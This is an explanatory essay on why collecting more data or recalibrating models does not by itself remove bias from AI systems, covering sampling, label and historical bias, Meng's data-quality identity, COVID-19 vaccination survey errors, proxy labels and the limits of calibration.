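# Why more data and recalibration do not by themselves remove bias from AI systems

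## What data bias is, and the two remedies often proposed

Data bias is a systematic skew in the records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which engineers collect examples and a program, called the model, finds patterns in them. People decide which examples to collect and how to describe them, and those decisions can leave some groups out or record the wrong thing about them. The system may then miss heart attacks in women, rank job applicants by sex or attach stereotypes to the people it describes. Two commonly proposed remedies are to gather more data and to adjust the algorithm, meaning the procedure that turns records into a model and the model's scores into decisions. How well either remedy works depends on where the skew was introduced.

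### How a model picks up what is in its records

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. Its records list each past borrower's features (income, occupation, existing debts) and a label for whether they repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, anywhere from a handful to many billions. During training, a program repeatedly computes the model's guesses for some borrowers, compares them with the labels, combines the mismatches into one number called the loss, and adjusts the formula's numbers slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, engineers test the model on records they held back from training. Language models are first trained the same way, except that the label is the next word of a text.

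The loss in that loop measures only the distance between guesses and labels, not fairness or truth, so the model keeps any regularity that helps it match the labels, including accidental ones. An article in Communications of the ACM, based on interviews with researchers, gives two examples. ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs, came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and its pictures of crabs tend to show them on dinner plates rather than in their natural habitat. Tuberculosis scans often come from poorer countries with older machines, and models learn to associate the machines' digital signature with the disease.

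Written records also overrepresent what people find worth remarking on. Hoiem's University of Illinois lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML* shows word counts from a Google collection of web text in which "murdered" occurs about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000. Readers know that murder is not seven times as common as blinking, but a model trained on such text has only the text to learn from.

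Sometimes an outside source shows that a pattern in the data is false. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women appear younger than men across occupations, although US Census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. The researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. According to Nature Asia, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average. It also gave them less experience, and when it graded the résumés it favoured older men, as Stanford University (2025) reports. The similarity between the media and ChatGPT's output suggests that the model learned the bias from its training data, but showing this would take an experiment that changes the data and retrains the model.

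### Bias, variance and unfairness

"Bias" has several meanings in this field (Hoiem's lecture lists five), and much depends on keeping two of them apart.

In statistics, bias is error that remains however large the sample is. Suppose a health office wants to know how often residents see a doctor, and asks them through a smartphone app. The true average is six visits a year, but people with the app are younger than the town as a whole and average four. Ten replies might average two and the next ten five. Variance measures this scatter, which shrinks as replies come in. For a plain average, a hundred times as many replies cut the typical scatter to a tenth. With a hundred thousand replies, the estimate is very close to four, which is still two visits too low. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, here 2² = 4, and only the variance depends on the number of replies.

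In ordinary speech, bias means unfair treatment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias broadly enough to include both unjust outcomes and mere differences in accuracy. Researchers measure both performance gaps and association bias under this heading. A performance gap is a difference in a system's accuracy between groups. Association bias is a model's tendency to link a group with a trait or role, such as women with "secretary".

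A system can be biased in the statistical sense without being biased in the ethical sense, and vice versa. A bank could correctly estimate that women in some region earn less, and still treat individual women unfairly because of that estimate. Variance, which a statistician would not call bias, can also be unfair, because a model's guesses about a group with few records are more erratic. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, write the gap in error between groups 0 and 1 as |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|, where N is noise (error that no model could avoid with the available features), B is bias in roughly the statistician's sense and V is variance. Unequal sample sizes can produce the variance term, which is the one that more data can shrink.

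### Sampling bias, label bias and historical bias

Sampling bias means that some people or cases are more likely than others to enter the data, in a way related to what the model is meant to learn. The doctor survey has this bias, and so do real datasets collected through smartphone apps. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that older and poorer people are less likely to own smartphones, so they are less likely to enter such datasets.

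Label bias occurs when the data covers the right people but the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome of interest. Suresh and Guttag imagine a company that counts errors at several factories and watches one of them more strictly. It records more errors there, whether or not the workers are any worse. If managers respond by watching that factory still more closely, they create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions determine which data it later learns from. Random recording errors are much less serious. Suresh and Guttag note that, given enough data, a model trained on data with random errors converges to what it would have learned from accurate measurements, but more data does not remove the effect of errors that differ by group.

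Historical bias is a difficult case because the records are accurate. In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would accurately reflect that share, but it might also help keep it that low. Whether the results should match the share is a question of values that can't be settled by collecting more accurate records. Google changed its results to show more women. Online images that make women look younger than they are show a different kind of bias, because the portrayal is inaccurate.

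### The decisions that come before training

A framing decision is a choice made before training about what to predict, for whom, from which sources, in which categories and by which measure of success. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that people who justify prediction-based decisions often make such choices implicitly. The later version of Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* covers these choices most fully, tracing seven sources of harm from data collection to deployment. The decisions below are listed roughly in the order a project meets them.

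Whether a dataset is representative depends on the population the system will serve. Records that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. A model trained on even a perfectly representative sample can perform poorly for a small group. If pregnant people make up 5% of a dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, the model has few examples from which to learn about pregnancy. Suresh and Guttag classify this as "representation bias," along with skewed sampling, but the problem here is variance, which more records of pregnant patients would reduce.

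The choice of data source can also introduce bias. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it are markedly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in a photograph from Pakistan or India. Speech recordings chosen for convenience have the same problem. The essay *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* notes that a voice recogniser trained mostly on audiobooks may struggle with accents.

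Most teams filter their source data, which can exclude some groups of people along with the unwanted content. To remove abuse and pornography from web text, teams often use blocklists, which discard any page containing listed words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, blocklists also remove a disproportionate share of text by and about minorities, including the language LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health.

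The target is what a system is meant to predict, and often nobody can measure it directly. Teams instead use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target, such as a credit score for creditworthiness, a grade average for student success, or health spending for health need. A proxy does harm when its relation to the target differs between groups. For example, police arrest people at different rates in different neighbourhoods for the same conduct, so arrest is a poor proxy for committing a crime.

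Labels can also be biased, because people assign them. In an example from Communications of the ACM, annotators may tag a woman in a lab coat as "nurse" more readily than as "doctor" or "chemist". Diagnoses are labels too, and doctors miss some conditions more often in women, particularly when the main symptom is self-reported pain.

The choice of categories can introduce bias. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to sort 1,000 faces by perceived race. The workers' answers matched the dataset's labels only 76% of the time, even though the researchers had collapsed seven categories into three. Using a single model for all groups can also introduce bias. HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex, so one model may suit no group especially well, even if the data contains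 equal numbers of each.

Finally, the measure of success can hide bias. Suppose a system is right for 99% of a group that makes up 95% of the test data, and for 60% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 97%. Face analysis had a similar problem. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets, so a product could fail on them and still score well.

Accuracy is also only one of the measures that can be compared between groups. If 200 of 1,000 people have the outcome, a base rate of 20%, and a system flags 240 people, 160 of them correctly, then it flags 80 people wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, which is 80 of 800, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, which is 80 of 240, or 33%. Someone wrongly flagged and an official working through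 a list of flagged names may care about different rates, and a system can have the same value of one rate for two groups while the other rate differs between them.

### The case for more data

Adding training data has worked well in practice. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a Facebook team, reviewed the fairness methods that companies had put into practice and judged that adding data, especially for under-represented groups, had achieved the most. After outside researchers showed that IBM's system for classifying faces by gender did badly on dark-skinned women, IBM retrained it on more representative images and reportedly cut the error rate for those women almost tenfold. Engineers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, found that their toxic-comment detector flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" or "muslim". They added neutral sentences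 with those words to the training data, and the system improved overall.

Another argument for intervening in the data is that any good learning system will find the same regularities in the same data, so swapping one model for another may change little. A more ambitious version of this approach is scaling, or training with more data, a larger model or more computation, in the hope that broad enough training will correct biases learned from limited data.

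IBM and Jigsaw, though, added examples chosen to fill a gap they had already found. Suresh and Guttag show why that matters with two invented cases. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she collects more records of women who had them, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, so he collects many more women's résumés with their ratings, but the model does not improve. This is because his labels are scores that people gave, and the new scores are biased in the same way as the old ones.

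They also put this in symbols. Let X and Y be the features and outcomes one wants to measure, and X′ and Y′ the recorded versions. A sampling function s picks which cases enter the data, and two measuring functions, r and t, turn X into X′ and Y into Y′. Collecting more data changes s but not r or t, so it can fix a bad sample but probably not a bad label. Collecting more data in the same way also doesn't help with historical bias, where the problem is in X and Y themselves. Deliberately over-sampling some cases might help, because the data would then no longer mirror the world.

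### The case for adjusting the algorithm

The other remedy assumes that the data will be biased and tries to compensate for it later. Olga Russakovsky, a Princeton computer scientist, said in Communications of the ACM, "At the end of the day, your data is going to have biases". Engineers can use reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. They can also add a fairness requirement to the loss, or leave the model alone and set different cut-offs for different groups. Makers of language models can also shape a model's behaviour in post-training, often with human ratings, after pre-training it on a very large body of text. All of these methods use the data already in hand, so they are quick and often cheap, and some need no retraining.

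"Calibration" has two senses. In the technical sense, a model's scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. Calibration within groups holds if, in each group, 30% of the people given a score of 30% turn out to have the recorded outcome. If 45% of the women with that score have it, recalibration adjusts the trained model's scores so that those women get 45%, which better informs anyone who relies on the number. In the loose sense, people use "calibrate" for almost any adjustment towards fairness. Both senses appear below, but "recalibration" refers only to the technical repair. That repair is limited because, as Bakalar and colleagues point out, calibration treats the recorded labels as the truth. If the label is arrest, a perfectly calibrated 30% means that 30% of such people get arrested, but the share who committed an offence remains unknown.

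### Is bias a data problem?

Researchers argued publicly about data bias in June 2020, after a Duke University system named PULSE, which turns blurred portraits into sharp ones, turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. One academic called the image a sign of the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Facebook, replied on Twitter, as Synced (2020) recounts, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the network behind PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of a well-known audit of face-analysis products, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." In a talk that Last Week in AI quotes, she said that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

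LeCun denied making any such reduction. In the thread that The Gradient reproduces, he listed five causes of societal bias: data, features, model architecture, the objective and deployment. But he argued that modern networks learn their own features, which leaves data as the primary source, and that the most efficient fix is to equalise how often each category appears in training. One critic answered that equalising is itself an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell, another computer scientist, objected that LeCun's framing takes responsibility away from the designer. Gebru declined to continue, and much of what followed concerned LeCun's tone. The two sides were closer than the quarrel suggests, since neither held that data is the only cause. Suresh and Guttag seem about right that the main problem with saying "data is biased" is that it treats data as a "static artifact", separate from the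 people and choices that produced it.

Maluleke and colleagues later tested part of LeCun's claim on StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator of the same family as the one inside PULSE. They trained it on sets of faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with the rest white, and the generated faces kept roughly the same mix each time, which supported the claim. They then looked at truncation, a common design choice that gives cleaner pictures by keeping the output near the average face. With a generator trained on a popular dataset that was 69% white and 4% Black, strong truncation cut the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%. With the mostly Black training set, truncation favoured Black faces, so it amplifies the skew in the training data, whichever group is the majority.

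Sara Hooker argues for attending to model design in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Data fixes such as resampling, she writes, require knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the harm, and having complete labels for those features and everything that can stand in for them. Large collections of images or text rarely meet either requirement. Ordinary engineering choices also shift errors onto rare cases. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware reduces accuracy mainly on under-represented groups, as do some techniques for protecting privacy. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because networks learn rare and difficult features late. Some of these choices are easier to change than a dataset. However, nearly all of Hooker's examples begin with a group that is scarce in the data, so they show that design can worsen or lessen the effects of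 that scarcity. They give no reason to think that a better design would fix the hiring model with the slanted ratings.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test in which a researcher named Rickman changed only the gendered words in 617 real long-term-care records and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma recast facts about women's cognitive decline and fracture risk as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The paper attributes the difference to training choices, but the two companies also used different training data, so the contrast shows that the gap is avoidable but not what prevented it in Llama 3.

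## What statistics proves about adding more data

Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, need some kind of medical care. A clinic records every such need in group A but only half of those in group B, perhaps because its staff take B's complaints less seriously. The records then show a need in 20% of group A and 10% of group B, which is a simple case of label bias.

An estimate from 1,000 of B's records has a standard error, the typical size of its random scatter, of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It would include the true value in 95% of samples if random scatter were the only problem. Here it extends about 1.9 points either side of 10%. With 1,000,000 records it extends only 0.06 points, from 9.94% to 10.06%. Both intervals miss the true figure of 20%. The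 bias adds 10² = 100 squared points to the expected squared error at either sample size, while the variance adds 0.9 at the smaller size and almost nothing at the larger, so the extra 999,000 records remove less than 1% of the expected squared error.

Nobody could detect the problem from the records alone, because they show only the share of people with the need multiplied by the share of needs that staff write down. 20% × 50% produces the same records as 10% × 100% or 40% × 25%. Separating these two shares takes a different kind of data. If doctors carefully examined 400 randomly chosen members of B, they would typically put the need near 20%, give or take 4 points. Their estimate would be much closer to the truth than the one from the million records, though much less precise.

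A model that knows each person's group will learn the two recorded rates and score B's members below equally needy members of A. A model that can't tell the groups apart will learn the overall recorded rate, which is 15% when it trains on 1,000 records from each group. If B's sample grows to a million, that rate falls to 10%, and the model's predictions get worse for both groups.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested something close to this example on seven real datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). In some runs they deleted members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested each model on unaltered records and compared how often it correctly identified people in each group who had the favourable outcome. On a census dataset used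 to identify high earners, the gap between men and women started at 8 percentage points. Deleting 80% of the women raised it to 9 points, while relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it with the false labels, though most of those differences were within the variation between runs. False labels widened the gap most where the other features revealed a person's group almost perfectly. Where those features revealed little, the false labels tended to lower both groups' scores, so the gap widened less.

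### An exact formula for sampling bias

Sampling bias occurs when the recorded answers are correct but come from the wrong mix of people. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives the exact tradeoff between data quantity and data quality for this kind of bias. It starts from a population of N people, n of whom are in the data. Let G be a person's answer, and let R be 1 if the data include that answer and 0 if they don't. The average of R over the population is then the fraction sampled, f = n/N. The derivation has four steps.

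1. The sample average adds up the answers of the people with R = 1 and divides by how many there are. That equals the population average of R × G, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the true average of G gives the error: (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f. The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of whether people with high answers are more likely to be in the data.
3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).
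4. Dividing by f leaves the identity:

error = (correlation between answering and the answer) × √((1 − f)/f) × (standard deviation of the answers)

The first term measures data quality. It is zero if the people who respond are no different, on average, from those who don't. The second measures data quantity, and depends on the fraction of the population in the data, not the number of people. The third measures how much people's answers differ; if everyone would give the same answer, a single reply is enough. The equation holds however the sample arose, because the right-hand side is only the left-hand side rewritten.

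Random sampling works because it makes the first term, the correlation, tiny. In a random sample the correlation is zero on average, and its typical size is about 1/√N, where N is the population size. When this is put into the identity, N cancels and the error shrinks with √n, where n is the sample size. This is why a random poll of 1,000 is about as good for a large country as for a small one. When people choose whether to respond, the correlation is very unlikely to be that small. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, it would have to be about 0.00008.

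The effect of a slightly larger correlation can be measured by the number of random responses that would give the same expected squared error. For a large population, this number is close to f / ((1 − f) × correlation²). Meng's main case is the 2016 presidential election. He guesses that all the late polls together reached 1% of eligible voters (f = 0.01), about 2.3 million people, and takes the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to a pollster to be −0.005. The formula gives (0.01/0.99) × 40,000, or about 400 random responses. In a tied race, this correlation means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else respond, so the polls put Trump at 47.5%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.06 points, but the actual error is 2.5 points.

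The 2.3 million is a rough guess, but some evidence supports the correlation. Meng estimated it by comparing a large online election survey with the votes people later cast. Estimating it requires an outside benchmark like this because everyone in the sample has R = 1, so the sample itself contains no direct information about the correlation.

The identity also shows when a large flawed dataset is the better choice. Meng compares a 1% random survey, to which 60% of people respond, with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The quantity term is about 26 times smaller for the records, so they give the smaller error unless their correlation is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. A difference that large is unlikely if similar people are missing from both. Coverage matters more if the survey's non-response is much less selective. In that case, if the records covered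 only 50% of the population, their advantage would fall to 13 times and Meng would no longer be confident in them.

But the identity does not account for recorded answers that are wrong. If the clinic in the first example had a record for every member of group B, f would be 1 and the formula would give an error of zero, but the recorded rate would still be 10 points too low.

### The test on vaccination surveys

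Researchers can rarely check a big survey against the truth. American COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021 were an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, May 2021 |
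|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 points, yet its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the paper's chart. The team calculated that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April were equivalent to fewer than 10 random ones for estimating the national rate. For comparison, a random sample of nine people typically misses a rate near 50% by about 17 points. A quarter of a million people are about 0.1% of American adults, which makes the quantity term about 32, so a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough to produce the whole error.

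Giving more weight to people from under-represented groups does not always remove the bias. The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, and the share of people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, was nearly 20 points lower in its weighted sample than in the population. That explains part of the error. But the Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. The team also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's weights. The reweighted wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. How the surveys recruited people seems to have mattered more than how they weighted them. Ipsos drew its panel from postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members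 who had none.

Small surveys aren't reliably better. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys the team examined also missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a benchmark and found that 29 differed by more than chance would explain, with a median error of 9.8 points. The result in India was more like the American one. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with about 25,000 responses erred by 37% on average, against 14% for one with about 2,700.

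Bradley and colleagues describe their result with Meng's phrase "Big Data Paradox", meaning that the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves, and write that a larger sample magnifies the effect of bias. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, agreed with their main point but objected to this wording. He argued that more data does not in itself increase bias, and that the two big surveys would have been just as biased if they had been smaller. Shiro Kuriwaki, a co-author, accepted that bias persists as the sample grows, but replied that it is "compounded" in the sense that it becomes a larger part of the total error. Meng added that the paradox lies in people's expectations, because the usual error bars shrink while the bias does not.

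The disagreement is mostly about words, and a small calculation shows what both sides accept. Suppose a survey overstates a true rate of 50% by 3 points on average, however many people respond. Its 95% interval will include the true rate about 91% of the time with 100 responses, about half the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000. More responses narrow the interval without reducing the bias, so the interval becomes a worse guide to how far the estimate may be from the truth.

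Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, raised a more substantial objection in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early version of the paper. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to spot local outbreaks and follow trends, and a constant bias does little harm to those uses. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, which is fewer than 250,000 but far more than 10.

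They also showed that the error can grow while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their model, half the population is four times as likely to answer the survey as the other half, and twice as likely to be vaccinated. When 20% of the more responsive half and 10% of the other half have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and the survey gives 18%. When those figures reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The error has risen from 3 percentage points to 12, so a rising error, or a rising correlation in Meng's formula, doesn't prove that a survey is getting worse. The survey in this model detects the increase but exaggerates it by a fifth. Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys also overstated the pace of vaccination.

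Finally, Reinhart and Tibshirani doubted that all of the error came from sampling. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and the possible answers included themselves and a relative. The big surveys asked respondents directly whether they had been vaccinated, and some unvaccinated people may not have wanted to admit it. Nobody had tested the two wordings side by side, so it is unclear how much this mattered. Their general point about comparisons seems right, as long as the bias is similar in the things being compared. In the clinic's records, the bias differs between groups A and B, so the records give a wrong comparison between them.

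### When more information about each person makes predictions worse

So far "more data" has meant more people. A team can also record more features of each person, and many researchers advise using every feature available. They reason that a model can ignore a useless feature and will gain from a useful one. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), the law professor Julian Nyarko sums up this attitude as "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that this advice can fail when the model learns from a proxy label.

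Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the team might add. The simple model predicts the average of Y′ among people with the same X. The complex model predicts the average of Y′ among people with the same X and the same Z. With unlimited data the complex model predicts Y′ at least as well. For Y, the algebra of squared errors gives:

error of complex model − error of simple model = V − 2C

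Here V is the variance of the complex model's predictions among people with the same X, and C is the covariance of those predictions with Y in the same group, both averaged over X. If the label is accurate, C equals V, the difference is −V, and the extra feature Z can only help. With a proxy, C can be smaller than V or even negative. The theorem covers the case where C is zero or negative at every value of X. The simple model then predicts the true outcome at least as well as the complex one, and strictly better whenever Z changes any predictions. By the formula, Z does harm whenever C is less than half of V, so it can do harm even when the theorem's condition is not met.

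Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is policing, with arrest as the proxy for offending and neighbourhood as Z. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in a given year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. Among residents with no arrest last year, 44% in the first neighbourhood will offend next year, compared with 49% in the second, because a clean record is stronger evidence of not having offended where police arrest more offenders. But police will arrest 22% of the first group next year and only 5% of the second. A model that is trained on arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore give higher scores to the group that is less likely to offend. Without neighbourhood as an input, it would give everyone with a clean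 record the same score.

This gives a simpler condition when the complex model's prediction is a straight-line function of Z. A team should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. In the example, among people with the same arrest record, heavy policing goes with more future arrests but less future offending. A team can check the correlation with the proxy in its own data. It usually can't check the correlation with the true outcome, because it used a proxy for lack of data on that outcome.

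The researchers' test on criminal records shows that which model does better depends on that unknown sign. Using data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, they trained a simple model on age and past arrests, and a complex model that also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. Real offending was unknown, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simple model did better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts offend less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and the complex model did when they assumed that such people offend sufficiently more. The results confirm the mathematics, but a court can't use them to determine which assumption is true.

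Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' health test had a measure of the true outcome. It used data from an audit of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, a proxy that is lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. To protect privacy, the auditors had released only synthetic records, built to preserve the statistical relations between the variables. The team trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. The team then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model enrolled more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size the team considered.

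This is good evidence that the effect can occur in realistic data, although it comes from one dataset and the researchers chose which 22 predictors to drop by thinking about what spending measures. The result doesn't support dropping features in general. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that leaving out a relevant feature can create bias even when the labels are fair. Suppose public service matters for a job, women who apply more often have a record of it, and the model has no feature for it. Other features that differ between men and women will then partly stand in for the missing one, and changing an applicant's apparent gender will change the score. According to the paper, this is often hard to distinguish from label bias in practice. Whether to add a feature depends on how the label came about, which a team has to find out from people who know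 how the records were made.

### When more data does help

More data helps most clearly when a group's error is mostly variance. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, which splits the gap between groups into noise, bias and variance, also gives a practical way to see how much of it will shrink. The researchers train the model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

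error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first part falls as the number of examples n grows, but the constant δ, which contains the noise and any remaining bias, stays the same. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* reports a test on the same kind of census data that Ceccon and colleagues used. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) by 40%. But the fitted curves level off, and even with unlimited data the researchers would still expect a gap of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

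The remaining gap needs a remedy other than more data. If δ differs between groups because the model is too rigid to fit both, a more flexible model can help. If it differs because the features predict the outcome less well in one group, the team needs new features. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that "managerial" is too coarse a category for women's jobs, and that finer categories might narrow the gap. In a test on book reviews, however, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

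The three parts are usually hard to measure separately. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible model, which nobody has. The curve avoids this problem because it requires only retraining on smaller samples, but it has two limits. It assumes that new examples will come from the same source as the old ones, so it can't predict the effect of adding records from a second hospital, for example. It also measures error against the recorded labels. For the clinic's group B, the curve would fall smoothly and then level off without showing that half the needs were missing. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* explicitly sets label bias aside.

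Suresh and Guttag noted that random label errors do little lasting damage once there are enough examples. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a matching result for features. If the proxy equals the true outcome plus an error that is independent of X and Z, adding an informative feature improves predictions of the true outcome. If that error doesn't average to zero, every prediction is off by the same amount, but the order of people's scores is still right. Yes-or-no labels behave a little differently. If the clinic had overlooked half the needs in both groups at random, both recorded rates would be 10%. Both would be too low, but the comparison between A and B would be fair, and a larger sample would make it more precise. So it is more important for a team to know whether its errors fall equally on everyone than to know how many there are.

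Skewed sampling is harmless, or at least correctable, when the chance of entering the data depends only on recorded variables. In the earlier smartphone survey, residents with the app averaged four doctor visits a year and the whole town averaged six. Suppose half the town is young and averages three visits, the other half is older and averages nine, and five-sixths of the replies come from the young. The raw average is then (5/6 × 3) + (1/6 × 9) = 4. If age is the only thing that affects who replies, the average within each age group is right, and weighting the groups equally gives (1/2 × 3) + (1/2 × 9) = 6. More replies now bring the estimate closer to the truth, especially replies from older people, whose average is based on fewer answers. The same holds for a sufficiently flexible predictive model that includes age as a feature, because features and outcome are related in the same way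 in the sample and the town.

Weighting fails if older people with the app are healthier than other older people and the survey doesn't ask about health. Something similar probably happened to the Household Pulse, which weighted on several characteristics and was still far off. Meng shows that even when weighting works, very unequal weights make the estimate less stable. Weighting also requires data from every group. If no older resident has the app, there is no average for that group to be weighted, however many young people reply.

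## What theory proves about calibration and fairness rules

Weighting changes how much each record counts, whereas recalibration changes only a trained model's scores. Its aim, calibration within groups, has a formal definition. Write S for the score, Y for the recorded outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it doesn't) and G for a person's group. Scores meet the definition if, for every score s and every group g:

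P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

The left-hand side is the share of people in group g with score s who have the outcome. Some papers use a weaker definition, which requires only that this share be the same in every group, even if it differs from the score.

Neither definition requires the scores to be informative. A model that gives every man the average outcome for men and every woman the average outcome for women is perfectly calibrated within both groups, although its scores don't distinguish between people of the same sex.

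### Why ordinary training tends to produce calibration

Suppose a model gives a score of 30% to a group of women, 45% of whom have the outcome, and the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome. The average loss for these women is 0.45 × 0.7² + 0.55 × 0.3² = 0.27. A score of 45% would lower it to 0.2475. Training reduces the loss, so it will raise the score on its own, unless the model can't distinguish these women from men with the same score.

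Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove a general version of this in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Their benchmark is the best possible prediction from all the features plus the person's group. If a model's squared loss exceeds the benchmark's by e, the average gap between people's scores and the true frequencies in their group is at most 4√e. For example, an excess of 0.0001 limits the gap to 4 percentage points. The guarantee for any single group is weaker for smaller groups. In practice, the excess is small if the model is flexible enough, has enough examples and can roughly infer people's groups from their other features.

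In a test on census records of 48,842 people, a simple model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender, and only slightly less so when the model could not see the group. They were also close to calibrated by age, by education and for combinations of race and gender. The remaining calibration gap shrank with more training examples, but among people with the same actual income level, average scores still differed between groups however many examples the model had.

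A company that shows its scores are calibrated by race has shown little more than that it trained the model competently on its own records. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate fairness standard only where one would already expect ordinary training to be fair.

### What a calibration check misses

The clinic's records show a need in 10% of group B, but the true figure is 20%. A score of 10% for B's members is perfectly calibrated to those records, so recalibration would not change it. Recalibration could even do harm. If another model gave B's members the correct score of 20%, that score would be twice the recorded rate, and recalibration would cut it to 10%.

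A calibrated score can also disadvantage a group even when every label is accurate. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. In the north of a city, every applicant has a 5% risk. In the south, half the applicants have steady incomes and a 5% risk, and the other half have a 35% risk. The bank scores people by district alone, which gives 5% in the north and 20% in the south. Black and white applicants in the same district default equally often, so the scores are calibrated by race. But if most Black applicants live in the south, the bank turns most of them away, including many who would have qualified if it had considered income.

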